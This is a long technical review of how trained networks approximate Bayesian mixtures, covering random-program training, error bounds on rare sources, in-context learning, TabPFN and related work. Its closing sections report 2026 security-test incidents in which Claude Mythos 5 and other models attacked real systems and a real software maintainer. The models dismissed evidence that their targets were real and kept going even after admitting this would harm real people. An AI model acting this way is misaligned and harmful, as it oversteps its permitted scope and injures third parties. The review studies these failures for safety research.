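The entropy doesn't depend on the network, and the KL divergence is zero only if the network's forecasts equal the mixture's. After perfect training, a network with fixed parameters would therefore make the same predictions as a Bayesian mixture whose prior is the make-up of the training data.

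Real training falls short of this. In *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks*, a review largely of their own group's work, Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2026) call the remaining divergence the amortization gap and attribute it to limited network capacity, finite training data and imperfect optimisation. The gap can be very small for simple sources. In one experiment they review, a coin's bias changed at unknown moments, and the networks' total loss over 256 flips came within roughly 0.01 nats of the exact Bayesian predictor's.

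### Training on random programs

Grau-Moya and colleagues wrote a small programming language, BrainPhoque, with seven instructions that move along a memory tape, change the number stored there, loop or print. Any string of instructions is a valid program. They drew instructions at random, ran each program for at most 1,000 steps with 200 memory cells, and kept up to 256 printed symbols. These limits exclude every pattern that takes more time or memory to produce, so the training mixture wasn't universal, but the researchers proved that it approaches Solomonoff's prior as the limits rise.

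They trained five kinds of network: plain recurrent networks, LSTMs (recurrent networks with a more durable memory), recurrent networks with an added stack, recurrent networks with an added tape, and Transformers, the architecture behind large language models. Each kind came in three sizes, and each network was trained on about 64 million sequences. The largest Transformer had six layers, which is tiny by current standards.

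For comparison, other networks trained on sources in which the probability of each bit depends on a varying number of earlier bits. An algorithm called context tree weighting computes the exact mixture over these sources, and the largest Transformer and the largest LSTM matched it on average over 6,000 test sequences. Another set of networks trained on 15 algorithmic tasks, such as reversing a string or adding binary numbers, and the largest Transformer did best on those.

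The results on random programs are harder to interpret because nobody can compute the exact mixture. As a substitute, Grau-Moya and colleagues took the program that had generated each sequence, removed its redundant instructions, and counted log₂ 7 ≈ 2.8 bits for each remaining instruction. Every network had a lower loss than this substitute. That is an achievement, since the networks never saw the programs, but the standard is lenient because it counts only one program for each sequence, while the mixture adds up the probabilities of all the programs that print it.

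Loss rose with the length of the program. An exact mixture would show the same pattern, since longer programs have smaller prior weights, so the result does not by itself show that the networks neglect complicated hypotheses.

Training on random programs also helped a little with other data. Transformers became slightly more accurate on the algorithmic tasks, and LSTMs transferred best to the sources with a varying memory.

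A mixture can include a very wide range of programs and still produce monotonous data. Only about 0.02% of the programs that Grau-Moya and colleagues sampled printed anything irregular. They raised this share to 2.5% by making some combinations of instructions more likely than others. This keeps the prior universal, but they had not yet retrained their networks on the improved samples.

Rare programs may also be missing from the training data. A particular string of ten instructions has a probability of 1 in 7^10, or about 1 in 282 million. If a pattern depends on that string and no equivalent program prints it, the pattern has only about a one in five chance of appearing even once in 64 million samples. The mixture gives the pattern a positive weight, but the training data most likely contains no example of it.

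### Beyond the training data

The networks were trained on sequences of 256 symbols. When the test sequences were longer, the Transformers' loss climbed steeply after symbol 256 and was often about ten times that of the other networks. LSTMs did best on the longer sequences. Context tree weighting does not have this problem, because Bayes' rule works the same way at any length.

Young and Witbrock (2024), in *Transformers As Approximations of Solomonoff Induction*, counted this as evidence against the idea in their title. They also suggested that the cause might simply be how these Transformers encoded position. Each position in the sequence had a fixed code, and the codes for positions after 256 never appeared in training. Genewein and colleagues also think this is the likely explanation. If so, a different way of encoding positions might fix the problem. But the argument that training leads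 to the mixture covers only data like the training data, and how a network behaves on other data depends on its architecture.

Much larger networks trained on text do transfer to very different data. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment in which forecasts from Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model, compressed image data to 48% of its original size and audio to 21%. PNG and FLAC, formats designed for images and audio, reached 62% and 30%. Chinchilla's figures leave out the size of the model. A text-trained Transformer with 3.2 million parameters more than doubled the size of the images. Heurtel-Depeiges, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) found in *Compression via Pre-Trained Transformers* that small models can learn several types of data at once but generally transfer poorly to types they haven't seen.

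Even large language models are not exact Bayesian predictors. If the order of the data doesn't matter and a Bayesian predictor extends a sequence by sampling from its own forecasts, its forecast for any later item should stay the same on average. Genewein and colleagues cite work by Fabian Falck and others that found systematic violations of this condition in leading language models. Ebtekar and colleagues defend universal induction as an ideal, but they claim only that there is evidence that frontier systems roughly approximate it.

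### What a small approximation error can cost

Li and Teng calculated how much a rough approximation can cost. They suppose that a network's expected log loss on the training distribution is at most η bits higher than the mixture's, added up over a whole sequence of any length. If a source has prior weight w, they prove that the network's total expected log loss on that source exceeds the source's own by at most

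1.58 × (log₂(1/w) + η/w) bits

The exact mixture's limit is just log₂(1/w). Leaving out the constant, the two terms compare as follows when η = 0.01:

| Prior weight w | Exact mixture, log₂(1/w) | Added by approximation, η/w |
|---|---|---|
| 2^(−5) | 5 bits | 0.3 bits |
| 2^(−10) | 10 bits | 10 bits |
| 2^(−20) | 20 bits | about 10,500 bits |
| 2^(−30) | 30 bits | about 10.7 million bits |

An η of 0.01 bits is not a pessimistic choice, since it is about what the networks achieved on the coins with changing biases.

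The 1/w appears because η is an average. If a source supplies one training sequence in a million, an extra loss of 10,000 bits on that source raises the average by only 0.01 bits.

Li and Teng prove that the η/w term is unavoidable by constructing a predictor that goes wrong only after a rare opening, or prefix. For example, 2^20 equally common sources could each print a different 20-bit string and then zeros forever. The exact mixture assigns probability ½ to each of the first 20 bits, for a total loss of 20 bits. After that, it assigns probability 1 to each zero and has no further loss.

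Suppose we change the predictor so that, after one particular 20-bit string, it gives 0 and 1 equal probability for each of the next 10,485 bits. Each of these forecasts loses one bit, but only one sequence in 2^20 begins with that string, so the average loss rises by 10,485/2^20, or just under 0.01 bits. On the affected source, the altered predictor loses 10,505 bits instead of 20. After ten thousand zeros in a row, it still treats the next bit as a fair coin flip, as Lindley's scientist did.

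The true source is among the hypotheses and the altered predictor receives the evidence, so its error is a failure to update. It gives the first 10,505 bits a probability of 2^(−10,505), whereas the exact mixture gives them 2^(−20).

The same thing can happen with the universal mixture. Many strings have no description much shorter than themselves. If a source prints such a string followed by zeros, hardly anything else in the mixture begins the same way, so the string's probability under the mixture is close to the source's own weight. Li and Teng use this to show that, for infinitely many sources, some predictor within η of the mixture has a total error of order η × 2^K, where K is the length of the source's shortest program.

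If η limits the extra loss over sequences of any length, the total extra loss on every source with positive weight is finite, so the predictor can't keep making badly wrong forecasts forever. But the 2024 networks trained on sequences of only 256 symbols, and a small average loss over those symbols doesn't limit later errors. It also allows many errors within the 256. In the example, failing to learn the zeros after one string would add 236 bits of loss by the end of the sequence but raise the average by only about 0.0002 bits. A predictor could fail this way on 44 of the sources and stay within the 0.01-bit limit.

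### Why average performance still looks excellent

The average loss over sources, weighted as in training, can be small even when the loss on a rare source is large. Li and Teng prove that the average extra log loss is at most η and the average extra squared error is at most 0.69η. Averaging their limits for the individual sources would give a much looser bound, because each source would contribute w × η/w = η and there may be infinitely many sources. That bound is too loose because a predictor can't have a loss of η/w on every source at once, although it can on one rare source.

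An ordinary test would therefore probably miss the problem. A random sample of 6,000 sequences has only about a 0.6% chance of including the affected source, which has a weight of one in a million. The largest networks matched context tree weighting over 6,000 sequences, which is good evidence about their performance on common sources but almost no evidence about sources this rare.

However, the theorem shows only that a low average loss doesn't rule out such predictors, not that training produces them. The predictor in the example handles over a million strings correctly and goes wrong after one only because it was constructed to. A trained network uses the same parameters for every sequence, so if it has learned to predict zeros after all the other strings, it will probably predict them after this one too. The bound also doesn't account for any tendency of gradient descent, the usual training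 method, to favour simple and regular solutions. The bad predictor differs for each source, so the theorem doesn't imply that any single network fails on all rare sources.

The danger is more realistic when a rare source requires a skill that the common ones don't, because training then does little to develop that skill. Li and Teng point to a parallel in distillation, where a small network learns to copy a larger one's predictions. Earlier studies found that distilled networks can perform well on average but worse on rare classes and underrepresented groups.

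Limited data make rare sources even harder to learn. A network may give probability zero to an event that never occurred in training, which makes its expected log loss infinite. Li and Teng avoid this by measuring squared error, and show that the part of the average error due to limited data shrinks exponentially as the number of training sequences grows. But the rate in their proof depends on the square of the probability of the rarest sequence. With a million equally likely sequences, the proof guarantees little without trillions of examples, although a network that generalises well could need far fewer.

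### Changing the mix of tasks

People rarely use a network on exactly the mix of tasks it trained on. Let C be the largest factor by which any source is more common in use than it was in training. Li and Teng prove that the average extra squared error is then of order

log C + Cη

If the mix doesn't change, C is 1 and the extra error is of order η, as before. If the data come from only one source, C is 1/w and the η/w term returns. Even an exact mixture would incur the log C term, because it starts with the wrong prior. The Cη term comes from the network's approximation.

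The formula gives a reason to add real or synthetic examples of important but rare tasks. Suppose a family of tasks makes up one training sequence in 2^20. When η is 0.01, its two terms are 20 and about 10,500. If the developers raise its share to 1%, the terms fall to about 6.6 and 1, however rare the family was originally, provided that the network gets equally close to the new mixture. Li and Teng see this as support for combining real data with the outputs of random programs, as Grau-Moya and colleagues had suggested. But the developers have to know which tasks are underrepresented in the data, so they can't add examples for a hypothesis that nobody thought of.

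The same reasoning applies to fine-tuning, which trains an existing network on new tasks. If 90% of the fine-tuning data are new and 10% repeat the original data, C is about 1.1 for the new tasks and 10 for the old ones. The terms for the old tasks are about 3.3 and 0.1. If the original data are not repeated, C is infinite for old tasks that the new data omit, and the theorem no longer limits the error on them. This fits the common observation that fine-tuned networks forget earlier skills.

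Changing the training objective could also protect rare tasks. If the training data are labelled by task family, developers can minimise the extra loss on the worst family instead of the average, and the network doesn't need the labels after training. Without labels, they can train on the square of each sequence's log loss, which penalises large failures more heavily. Li and Teng prove that the approximation term is then of order √(η/w), but the bound gains a term that grows with the logarithm of the sequence length. For w = 2^(−20) and η = 0.01, √(η/w) is about 100, while η/w is about 10,500. This comparison is rough, because η in the new bound measures the excess in squared loss.

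The choice of reference machine is another change in the mix of tasks. Suppose a network trains on programs for one universal machine, and its users weight tasks by the prior of another. If the lengths of the shortest programs differ by at most c bits, the weights 2^(−K) differ by a factor of at most 2^c. Rescaling them to add up to one can contribute another 2^c, so C is at most 4^c and the extra error is of order

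c + 4^c × η

With c = 5 and η = 0.01, the terms are 5 and about 10. With c = 20, they are 20 and about 11 billion. The argument that the choice of machine is harmless in the long run is therefore much weaker for a network that only approximates the mixture. With compilers of realistic length, the bound is too large to give a useful guarantee, though it is a worst case and actual networks may do far better.

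## Transformers trained on many synthetic tasks

Li and Teng's bound limits a network's errors on a rare source, but not on a task that never appeared in training and so has a prior weight of zero. An exact Bayesian with that prior could never learn such a task. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) found that a transformer sometimes can, if it trained on enough other tasks.

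### Two ideal predictors

In their experiment, a task is a list of eight numbers, w. The network's input contains up to 16 examples of a single task. In each example, x is a random list of eight numbers, and y is the sum of those numbers weighted by w, plus noise with a variance of 0.25. The network predicts y for a new x while its parameters stay fixed, which researchers call *in-context learning*.

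Raventós and colleagues drew a fixed number of tasks from a standard normal distribution and trained the network only on those. Every training sequence had new inputs and noise, so the network could memorise the tasks but not the examples. It trained on 128 million sequences, or about 7,800 per task when there were 2^14 (16,384) tasks.

They compared the network with two exact Bayesian predictors. One, the memorising predictor, gives equal prior weight to each training task and none to any other task, so it is the best possible predictor on the training tasks. The other, ridge regression, has the whole normal distribution as its prior, so it is the best possible predictor on new tasks drawn from that distribution.

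Suppose each task is defined by a single slope. The training tasks have slopes 0 and 1, and a new task has slope 0.6. The memorising predictor is misspecified. Each example favours slope 1 over slope 0 by 0.4 nats on average, so after 16 examples the odds are about 600 to 1 in favour of slope 1, and they grow with more examples. Ridge regression would estimate a slope of about 0.59 from the same 16 examples.

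With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer behaved like the memorising predictor and did badly on new tasks. With more tasks, it moved towards ridge regression. Raventós and colleagues found a *task diversity threshold* between 2^14 and 2^15 tasks. Below this threshold, training on more sequences from the same tasks made the network more like the memorising predictor, but above it, further training brought the network closer to ridge regression, even though memorising would have given a lower training loss.

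Even 2^14 training tasks are sparse in eight dimensions. Tasks have a typical length of 2.8, and a typical new task is still about 1 unit from the nearest training task. A predictor that settled on that training task would have an average squared error of about 1, on top of the noise. Raventós and colleagues also tested whether the transformer had just memorised a blurred version of the training tasks. They spread the memorising predictor's probability slightly around each training task and chose the best amount of spread, but the transformer still did better on new tasks.

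The network therefore overcomes misspecification, and can learn new tasks, because it departs from the mixture it trained on. For the networks trained on random programs, any departure from the exact mixture was a disadvantage.

The threshold varied with the setup. It was between 2^11 and 2^12 for a smaller transformer, and it rose from roughly 2^14 to 2^16 as the number of dimensions went from 8 to 32. Weight decay, which penalises large parameters during training, lowered the threshold but also made the predictions worse.

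### Why a network learns the general rule

Ridge regression is a short procedure, while the memorising predictor has to store every task. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, treat training as a Bayesian choice between the two. After N training steps, the log odds in favour of memorising are

γN^(1−α) × ΔL − ΔC

where ΔL is the amount by which memorising lowers the average training loss, and ΔC is a penalty for its extra complexity, which they estimate by compressing each predictor's code and data. The constants α and γ, and another constant inside ΔC, come from fitting the formula to trained networks.

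Early in training the complexity penalty dominates, so the network follows the general rule. Later the loss term outweighs the penalty, and the network switches to the other predictor. Adding tasks raises ΔC and lowers ΔL, and both changes delay the switch. If α were ½, halving ΔL would make the general rule last four times as long. The formula fitted transformers well in regression, classification and drawing balls from urns. Its predicted balance between the two predictors had a correlation of at least 0.98 with the observed balance.

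Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, give a more specific explanation. A model can estimate w by multiplying each example's x by its y and adding up the results. Learning this rule requires only the mean and covariance of the training tasks. The memorising predictor adds corrections that depend on finer statistics, which take far more data to learn. In their account, a model that has learned the general rule has partly learned the memorising one.

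They tested this on a simple model whose features stay fixed during training. They trained it on only four tasks in three dimensions, placed at the corners of a regular tetrahedron centred on zero so that their mean and covariance match those of a standard normal distribution. The model did almost perfectly on new tasks, and after a billion training samples it had not started to memorise the four training tasks.

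Turnbull and Simon then trained 12-layer transformers on sets of 256 tasks, with each set adjusted to have the right mean and covariance. With ordinary random tasks, the network approached ridge regression, the general rule, and later memorised the tasks. When they chose tasks with no excess kurtosis, a fourth-order measure of how far a distribution departs from normal, the network kept the general rule for the whole run. With 30% of the usual excess kurtosis, it started to memorise later.

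Every set had 256 tasks, so neither the number of tasks nor the length of the list fully explains the result. More tasks seem to help largely because a bigger random sample looks more like the distribution it came from. This is encouraging for designers who know what that distribution should be, but nobody knows that for tasks such as following written instructions.

### Whether the general rule lasts

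Raventós and colleagues trained small transformers for four times as long, up to two million steps, and the threshold did not change. Above it, the networks kept getting closer to ridge regression.

*Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) examined the range just below the threshold. When the two-layer network was trained on 16 to 128 tasks, its error on new tasks fell towards that of ridge regression, then rose again as the network memorised the training tasks. With 362 or more tasks, its error reached that of ridge regression and stayed there. This surprised the researchers because their explanation, which is also based on a tradeoff between loss and complexity, implies that networks should always end up memorising. They left open whether the networks trained on 362 or more tasks lacked the capacity or the training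 time to memorise.

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, offer evidence that capacity is the reason. Their tasks were Markov chains, in which the next state depends only on the current one. They found two thresholds in the number of chains. Between them, the circuit for the general rule forms before the circuit for memorising, but memorising eventually takes over. The general rule lasts longer as the number of chains approaches the upper threshold, about four times as long each time the remaining distance halves. Above the upper threshold, the network seems unable to store any of the chains reliably, so Gibson and colleagues suggest that it follows the general rule indefinitely.

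In the balls-and-urns task, Wurgaft and colleagues saw a slow drift towards memorising even with many tasks, contrary to what Raventós and colleagues had reported for regression. *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (2026) derives a similar pattern for a model of documents and topics, in which the general solution is stable only for a period that grows with the number of topics.

With finitely many tasks, memorising them always lowers the training loss at least slightly, so a network probably keeps the general rule permanently only if it can't store the tasks. Greater capacity makes memorising more likely. Wurgaft and colleagues found that networks with wider layers memorised more, and Raventós and colleagues found that enlarging a small transformer raised its threshold number of tasks. Below the threshold, more training on the same tasks makes the network worse at new ones, so the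 remedy is to add tasks or stop training early.

### How far beyond the training tasks

So far, the new tasks came from the same distribution as the training tasks. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, excluded a region of tasks from training. Each task was a point on a sphere in ten dimensions, and the training tasks all lay within a certain angle of one pole. When that angle was below about 120°, the network did well on tasks inside the training region but worse on tasks outside it. When the angle was larger, it did well everywhere, including near the opposite pole.

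An exact Bayesian learner whose prior covered only the 120° region could not do this. However many examples it saw from a task 175° from the pole, it would at best settle on a task at the edge of the region, 55° from the true one, with an average squared error of 0.85.

However, the network extrapolated less than it might seem from the angles. In ten dimensions, nearly all of a sphere's surface is close to its equator, so the 120° region contains about 94% of all tasks. When Goddard and colleagues added noise, the critical angle rose to about 135°, which covers more than 99%. Their weaker result is in some ways more impressive, because networks trained on a 45° region, less than 1% of the sphere, already beat the exact Bayesian near the opposite pole, though their errors there were still large.

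The networks trained on narrow regions also had an advantage when examples were few. They beat ordinary least squares on tasks inside those regions, where their narrow prior was correct.

All of these tasks are linear, so even the most distant ones have the same form as the training tasks. *A Unified Framework for In-Context Learning with Causal and Masked Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that networks may fail on new kinds of mapping and instead choose among mechanisms from their training. It also proves, under certain assumptions, that the extra error grows at most in proportion to a measure of distance between the training and new tasks.

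### A designed prior for real tables

A *prior-data fitted network* applies this method to practical problems. Its designers choose a prior, generate many synthetic data sets from it, and train a network to predict hidden values in them. Users then give the trained network a real data set as input, without changing the network's parameters. The best-known example, TabPFN, predicts one column of a table from the others. *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (Hollmann, Müller and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) presented its second version.

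Most of the prior consists of random *structural causal models*, in which each variable is a function of some of the others, plus noise. The generator runs the model once for each row, then makes some variables the visible columns and another the target. The target may cause the visible columns, as a disease causes symptoms, or be caused by them. The original version also used neural networks with random parameters as generators. *TabClustPFN* (2026), which describes a related network for finding clusters, puts TabPFN's training data at about 130 million data sets, with nonlinear relationships, uneven noise and a mixture of numbers and categories.

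TabPFN does well on many real tables, although the synthetic tables it trains on describe nothing real. *TabPFN-2.5* (2025), from Prior Labs, the company that develops the network, reports results for a version that accepts up to 50,000 rows and 2,000 columns. On a standard set of classification problems, this version outperformed any other model in a single forward pass, without further training. *TabPFN-3* and *TabPFN-3.5* followed in 2026. But *Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions* reports equal performance on medical data.

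### Why more rows may not be enough

The original TabPFN was trained on tables of at most 1,023 rows, but its predictions kept improving on larger tables. In *Statistical Foundations of Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, Nagler (2023) explained why and where the improvement stops.

A forecast's error has two parts. Its *variance* is how much the forecast would change with a different random sample of rows, and its *bias* is the error that remains after averaging over all such samples. A transformer combines the rows using attention weights that add up to one, so each row counts for less as the table grows. Nagler proved that this makes the variance of a one-layer transformer shrink to zero, whatever the network learned in training.

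Bias is harder to remove. Nagler proved that if a predictor's bias vanishes for a rich enough set of problems, its forecast must eventually depend only on rows close to the one it is predicting. Attention gives more weight to similar rows, but it always gives some weight to the others.

A simpler predictor has the same problem. Suppose x is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the true probability of a "yes" is x². To predict at x = 0.5, where the true probability is 25%, the predictor takes the share of "yes" answers among rows with x between 0.2 and 0.8, which is 28% on average. With 100 rows, random variation has a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points and hides the bias. With 10,000 rows it is only 0.6 points, and the predictor is reliably wrong by about 3 points. Narrowing the window as the data accumulate fixes this.

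Nagler tested TabPFN on 500 simulated tables with five input columns. The variance fell in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of rows. The bias fell until n was about 1,000, roughly the largest size in training, and then levelled off. An exact Bayesian whose prior gave weight to the true process would have kept improving, so the plateau looks more like a failure to process the evidence than a missing hypothesis. Still, TabPFN handled long inputs better than the Transformers trained on random programs. It treats the rows as an unordered set, so longer inputs don't introduce unfamiliar position codes.

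Nagler reduced the bias further without retraining the network, by giving it only the rows nearest to the one it was predicting. From a table of 10,000 rows, it received 60. The bias then continued to fall as the table grew beyond 1,000 rows, and the variance was only slightly higher. Nagler tested an early version of the network on one simulated problem, so the result doesn't show where the bias levels off in versions that accept far larger tables.

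### When real tables don't fit the prior

A misspecified prior is a separate problem. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) explains that the theory supports the network's accuracy and predicted probabilities only if the prior adequately captures the process that generated the data. Loans may default for reasons that random causal models rarely reproduce, and only tests on real loans can show how much this matters.

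As a remedy, developers have widened the mixture of synthetic tasks to include common defects of real tables. *On the Uncertainty Quantification Ability of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes how later priors added missing values, useless columns and outliers. But *Shaping the Prior* (2026) points out that the second version of TabPFN also changed its architecture, so its gains cannot be attributed to the new prior alone. It adds that researchers had not systematically tested which parts of such priors matter.

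There is clearer evidence that retraining helps. Prior Labs fine-tuned TabPFN-2.5 on real tables, and its performance on the benchmark improved again. Fine-tuning helps when the new data resemble the tables used for it, but it may not help with an unusual table.

Another option is to change the data instead of the network. Prior Labs' *Add v3 OOD checkpoints + README rows* introduces versions of the network for data unlike the training tables. They have exactly the same parameters as the standard versions and differ only in how they rescale the input, for example by compressing extreme values. This may help if a table is unusual because of its scale, but rescaling can't make the network recognise a kind of relationship it never learned. A user would also need to know when to switch, and *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) looks for ways to detect shifts in the data that harm predictions.

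### Agents with a broad training distribution

Researchers also train agents on many tasks, then fix their parameters and let them learn a new task from their own history of actions and rewards. *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that such agents improve on new tasks as this history grows, even when the new tasks differ considerably from the training tasks. *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that early agents had little success outside their training distribution and that later ones did much better.

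Training on a broad mixture of tasks has not been enough by itself to make agents perform well on new ones. *Algorithm distillation* trains a network to imitate the learning histories of other agents. *Vintix II* (2026) describes a 2025 project that applied this method to a large data set covering many domains. The agent adapted well on its training tasks, but its performance on unseen tasks was limited. Unseen tasks can differ from training tasks in their rewards, in how the environment responds, or both, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of a new reward rule.

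*Vintix II* instead builds on the *decision-pretrained transformer*, which learns to predict the best action and approximates Thompson sampling. This changes how the agent explores, but an agent that copied Thompson sampling exactly would still be limited by its training distribution. If it trained on ten-armed bandits in which the best arm was always among the first five, it would give the other five no chance of being the best. It would never pull arm eight, so a longer history would not help in a new task where only that arm gave a reward. It would need training tasks in which the later arms are sometimes the best, or it would need to depart far enough from the exact mixture, as the regression transformers tend to do.

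## Language models that dismissed evidence about the date or their surroundings

A language model's training data end months before its release, so people always use it after the period the data cover. In November 2025 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried Google's Gemini 3 a day before its release and could not convince it that the year was 2025.

### Gemini 3 and the year 2025

Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* reports that the model's training data ran only through 2024 and that it had no internet connection at first. When Karpathy offered proof of the date, the model treated it as fabricated and accused him of trickery. It accepted the date after a Google search, according to The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion*, then apologised and said it was suffering from "temporal shock".

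A Bayesian could also remain unconvinced by any amount of evidence from one person. Suppose it assigns 99% probability to "it is 2024 and the user is faking the evidence" and 1% to "it is 2025 and the user is honest". If it expects a skilled faker to produce equally convincing articles, each article has a likelihood ratio of 1, and the odds stay at 99 to 1 however many articles the user provides. An agent with a dogmatic prior keeps believing in the threat for the same reason. Search results are better evidence because the user doesn't supply them. If the user had only a one in 10,000 chance of being able to fake them, the results would move the odds to about 100 to 1 in favour of 2025.

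The model's bigger mistake was probably its initial estimate of the date. Developers need months to train and test a model, so one with data through 2024 should predict that its users are living in 2025 or later. But its training text contains many documents from 2024 and earlier and hardly any from afterwards, which may have led it to treat 2024 as the present. It evidently assigned 2025 some probability, since it recovered. A single conversation can't show how common the problem was, though Storyboard18's *Google’s Gemini 3 fell into ‘temporal shock’* (2025) mentions users who had similar arguments with language models about facts such as the identity of political leaders.

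A model can also make this error without showing it in its answers. In *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, a writer asked the model to edit a nonfiction newsletter about recent events. In its summarised reasoning, the model described the text as a "purely fictional scenario" set in 2025, then turned to editing it for flow and clarity.

Some later models still found the date suspicious. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 whether a person it was dealing with was real. In 12% of its answers, the model cited the year 2026 as a sign that its surroundings were simulated, although Anthropic had released it in June 2026. In about 1%, it argued that independent websites agreeing on the date showed how good the simulation was. A web search can't correct a model that reasons this way, because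 the model now suspects the web as well as the user.

### Real systems that models called simulated

This suspicion had consequences in 2026, when Claude models acted against real systems during security tests. In September Anthropic published an assessment of four such incidents. In each test, the model was given a fictional exercise and told that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. The models had good reason to trust the source of this false statement.

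In July, Anthropic initially accepted that the models attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. It withdrew this explanation in its September assessment, saying it relied too heavily on what the models said they believed.

The most serious incident involved Mythos 5. Anthropic's researchers showed separate copies of the model the outputs it had received during the incident, one at a time, and asked whether each came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be real. In its written reasoning during the incident, the model recognised only 1% as signs of the real internet, described 72% as part of the simulation, and did not address the question for the other 27%.

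Part of that gap is justified, because the copies had not read the statement that there was no internet access. But this much evidence should overcome even a strong prior. If the model had started at a million to one against a real connection, and each independent sign had doubled the odds, 20 signs would have brought them to even, and the transcript contains nearly 1,900 actions. Only a perfect copy of the internet would explain the signs equally well, and that hypothesis deserves a tiny prior because building such a copy for a security exercise would be extremely difficult.

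The model also became worse at recognizing that its actions might affect real systems. The researchers paused the transcript at many points and asked whether they might. Soon after the model committed to its plan, it said they might in about 88% of answers. The share fell to about 15% by action 250 and was near zero by the time the model carried out the plan, around action 1,400. When the software later replaced the model's working history with a summary, the share jumped to about 40%.

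The jump suggests that the model had been treating its own earlier conclusions as evidence. This mistake can turn a weak belief into near-certainty without any new information. For example, a learner that is 60% sure of something has odds of 1.5 to 1. If it rereads its conclusion ten times and counts each reading as an independent report, multiplying the odds by 1.5 each time, it becomes 99% sure.

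### Which belief the action depended on

Anthropic's researchers then edited the transcripts and reran the models to see what would change their behaviour. They added signs of a real system, such as genuine-looking certificate information, just before Mythos 5 committed to its plan. With those signs, Mythos 5 said the target might be real in about 88% of runs, up from about 11%, but it acted outside the exercise in about 45% of runs either way.

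A plain statement worked better. When the latest output included a statement that the host was on the public internet and was not a replica, the model never continued with its original approach, though in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

The two other models that Anthropic studied in depth responded differently:

| Model | What it said about the target | What changed its behaviour |
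|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Simulated | An outright statement that the target was real, but not strong hints |
| Internal research model | Simulated | A sentence in its own reasoning saying that the target was real |
| Opus 4.7 | Real, but part of the exercise | Notices that it had no permission |

The internal research model spent a long time testing whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was in a sealed copy. In its reasoning, the model counted 31% of the evidence from this period as pointing to a real system, while a separate copy of the model counted 66%. It later recognised a real company's name and stopped, which was lucky, because it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of reruns from that point. It stopped every time when the researchers started its reasoning with a statement that the environment was real, and never when the statement said the environment was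 simulated. The model's behaviour therefore depended on its belief about the environment, and the difficulty was getting it to form the right one.

When asked directly, Opus 4.7 correctly said that the company was real in 89% of answers, but wrongly said that it had authorisation in 75%. A record showing that the company had existed for years made almost no difference, as 67% of runs continued to interact with the company's system, compared with 69% without the record. A notice that access was not permitted cut this to 23%, and most of those runs only read from the system without changing anything. A ban from the operator cut it to zero.

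### Replaying an incident with the truth written in

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar incident in July 2026, in tests where it had deliberately given models internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the most severe case, it targeted the maintainer of a real software project. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported in August that the institute could not say at first to what extent the model had thought it was in a fictional test.

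Järviniemi and colleagues at the institute investigated this by replaying the incident in a simulation. A model on a long task periodically summarises its work and continues from the summary. They took the summary from just before a key step, removed wording that misleadingly described real people as simulated, and added up to 16 explicit or implicit clarifications that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They did 25 runs at each of nine levels, from no clarifications to all 16.

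After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 said more often than not, when asked, that continuing would harm a real person and was outside the scope of the task. But even with all 16 clarifications, it continued in all 25 runs, so the true rate of continuing is very likely above 88%. Adding a section that explicitly told it not to attack reduced the number of runs in which it continued to 3 out of 25.

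Like Mythos 5, Opus 4.8, Opus 5, Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol often continued even when they would say, if asked, that doing so would harm real people. This gap between their answers and their actions depends somewhat on how the question is worded. When the question was just whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 clearly showed the gap.

The researchers also questioned Mythos 5 after every turn of the 25 runs with all the clarifications. The longer it had been pursuing the maintainer, the more often it said that the maintainer was simulated. Its answers mostly moved against the evidence that arrived in the meantime, as judged by another model, Opus 5. Opus 5 found evidence against a connection between the maintainer and the test in 18 runs, no net evidence in six, and evidence for a connection in one.

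Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of invalid argument in the models' answers, all supporting the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. The most common, in 90% of Mythos 5's answers, was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant. Human developers often have such files, so the file is very weak evidence that the maintainer was simulated. Another argument was that an exercise must have a solution, so the maintainer must be part of it. This is circular because it assumes that the route through the maintainer was the intended solution.

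### A belief that would not update, or conduct that ignored it

Anthropic's comparison of 79% with 1% suggests a belief that failed to update. In AISI's replay, the model updated its answers about the maintainer but did not change its behavior, which suggests a different problem. Anthropic's experiment with added signs of reality had the same result as AISI's replay, so the two investigations agree more than their headline findings suggest.

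Some of an agent's beliefs may not affect its choice. Suppose an agent gains 1 unit of utility from finishing a task and loses c units if this harms a real person. If it assigns probability p to the target being real, it continues when p × c is less than 1. With c = 100, it should stop once p exceeds 1%. With c = ½, it continues even if it is certain that the target is real, so no evidence about the target could make it stop.

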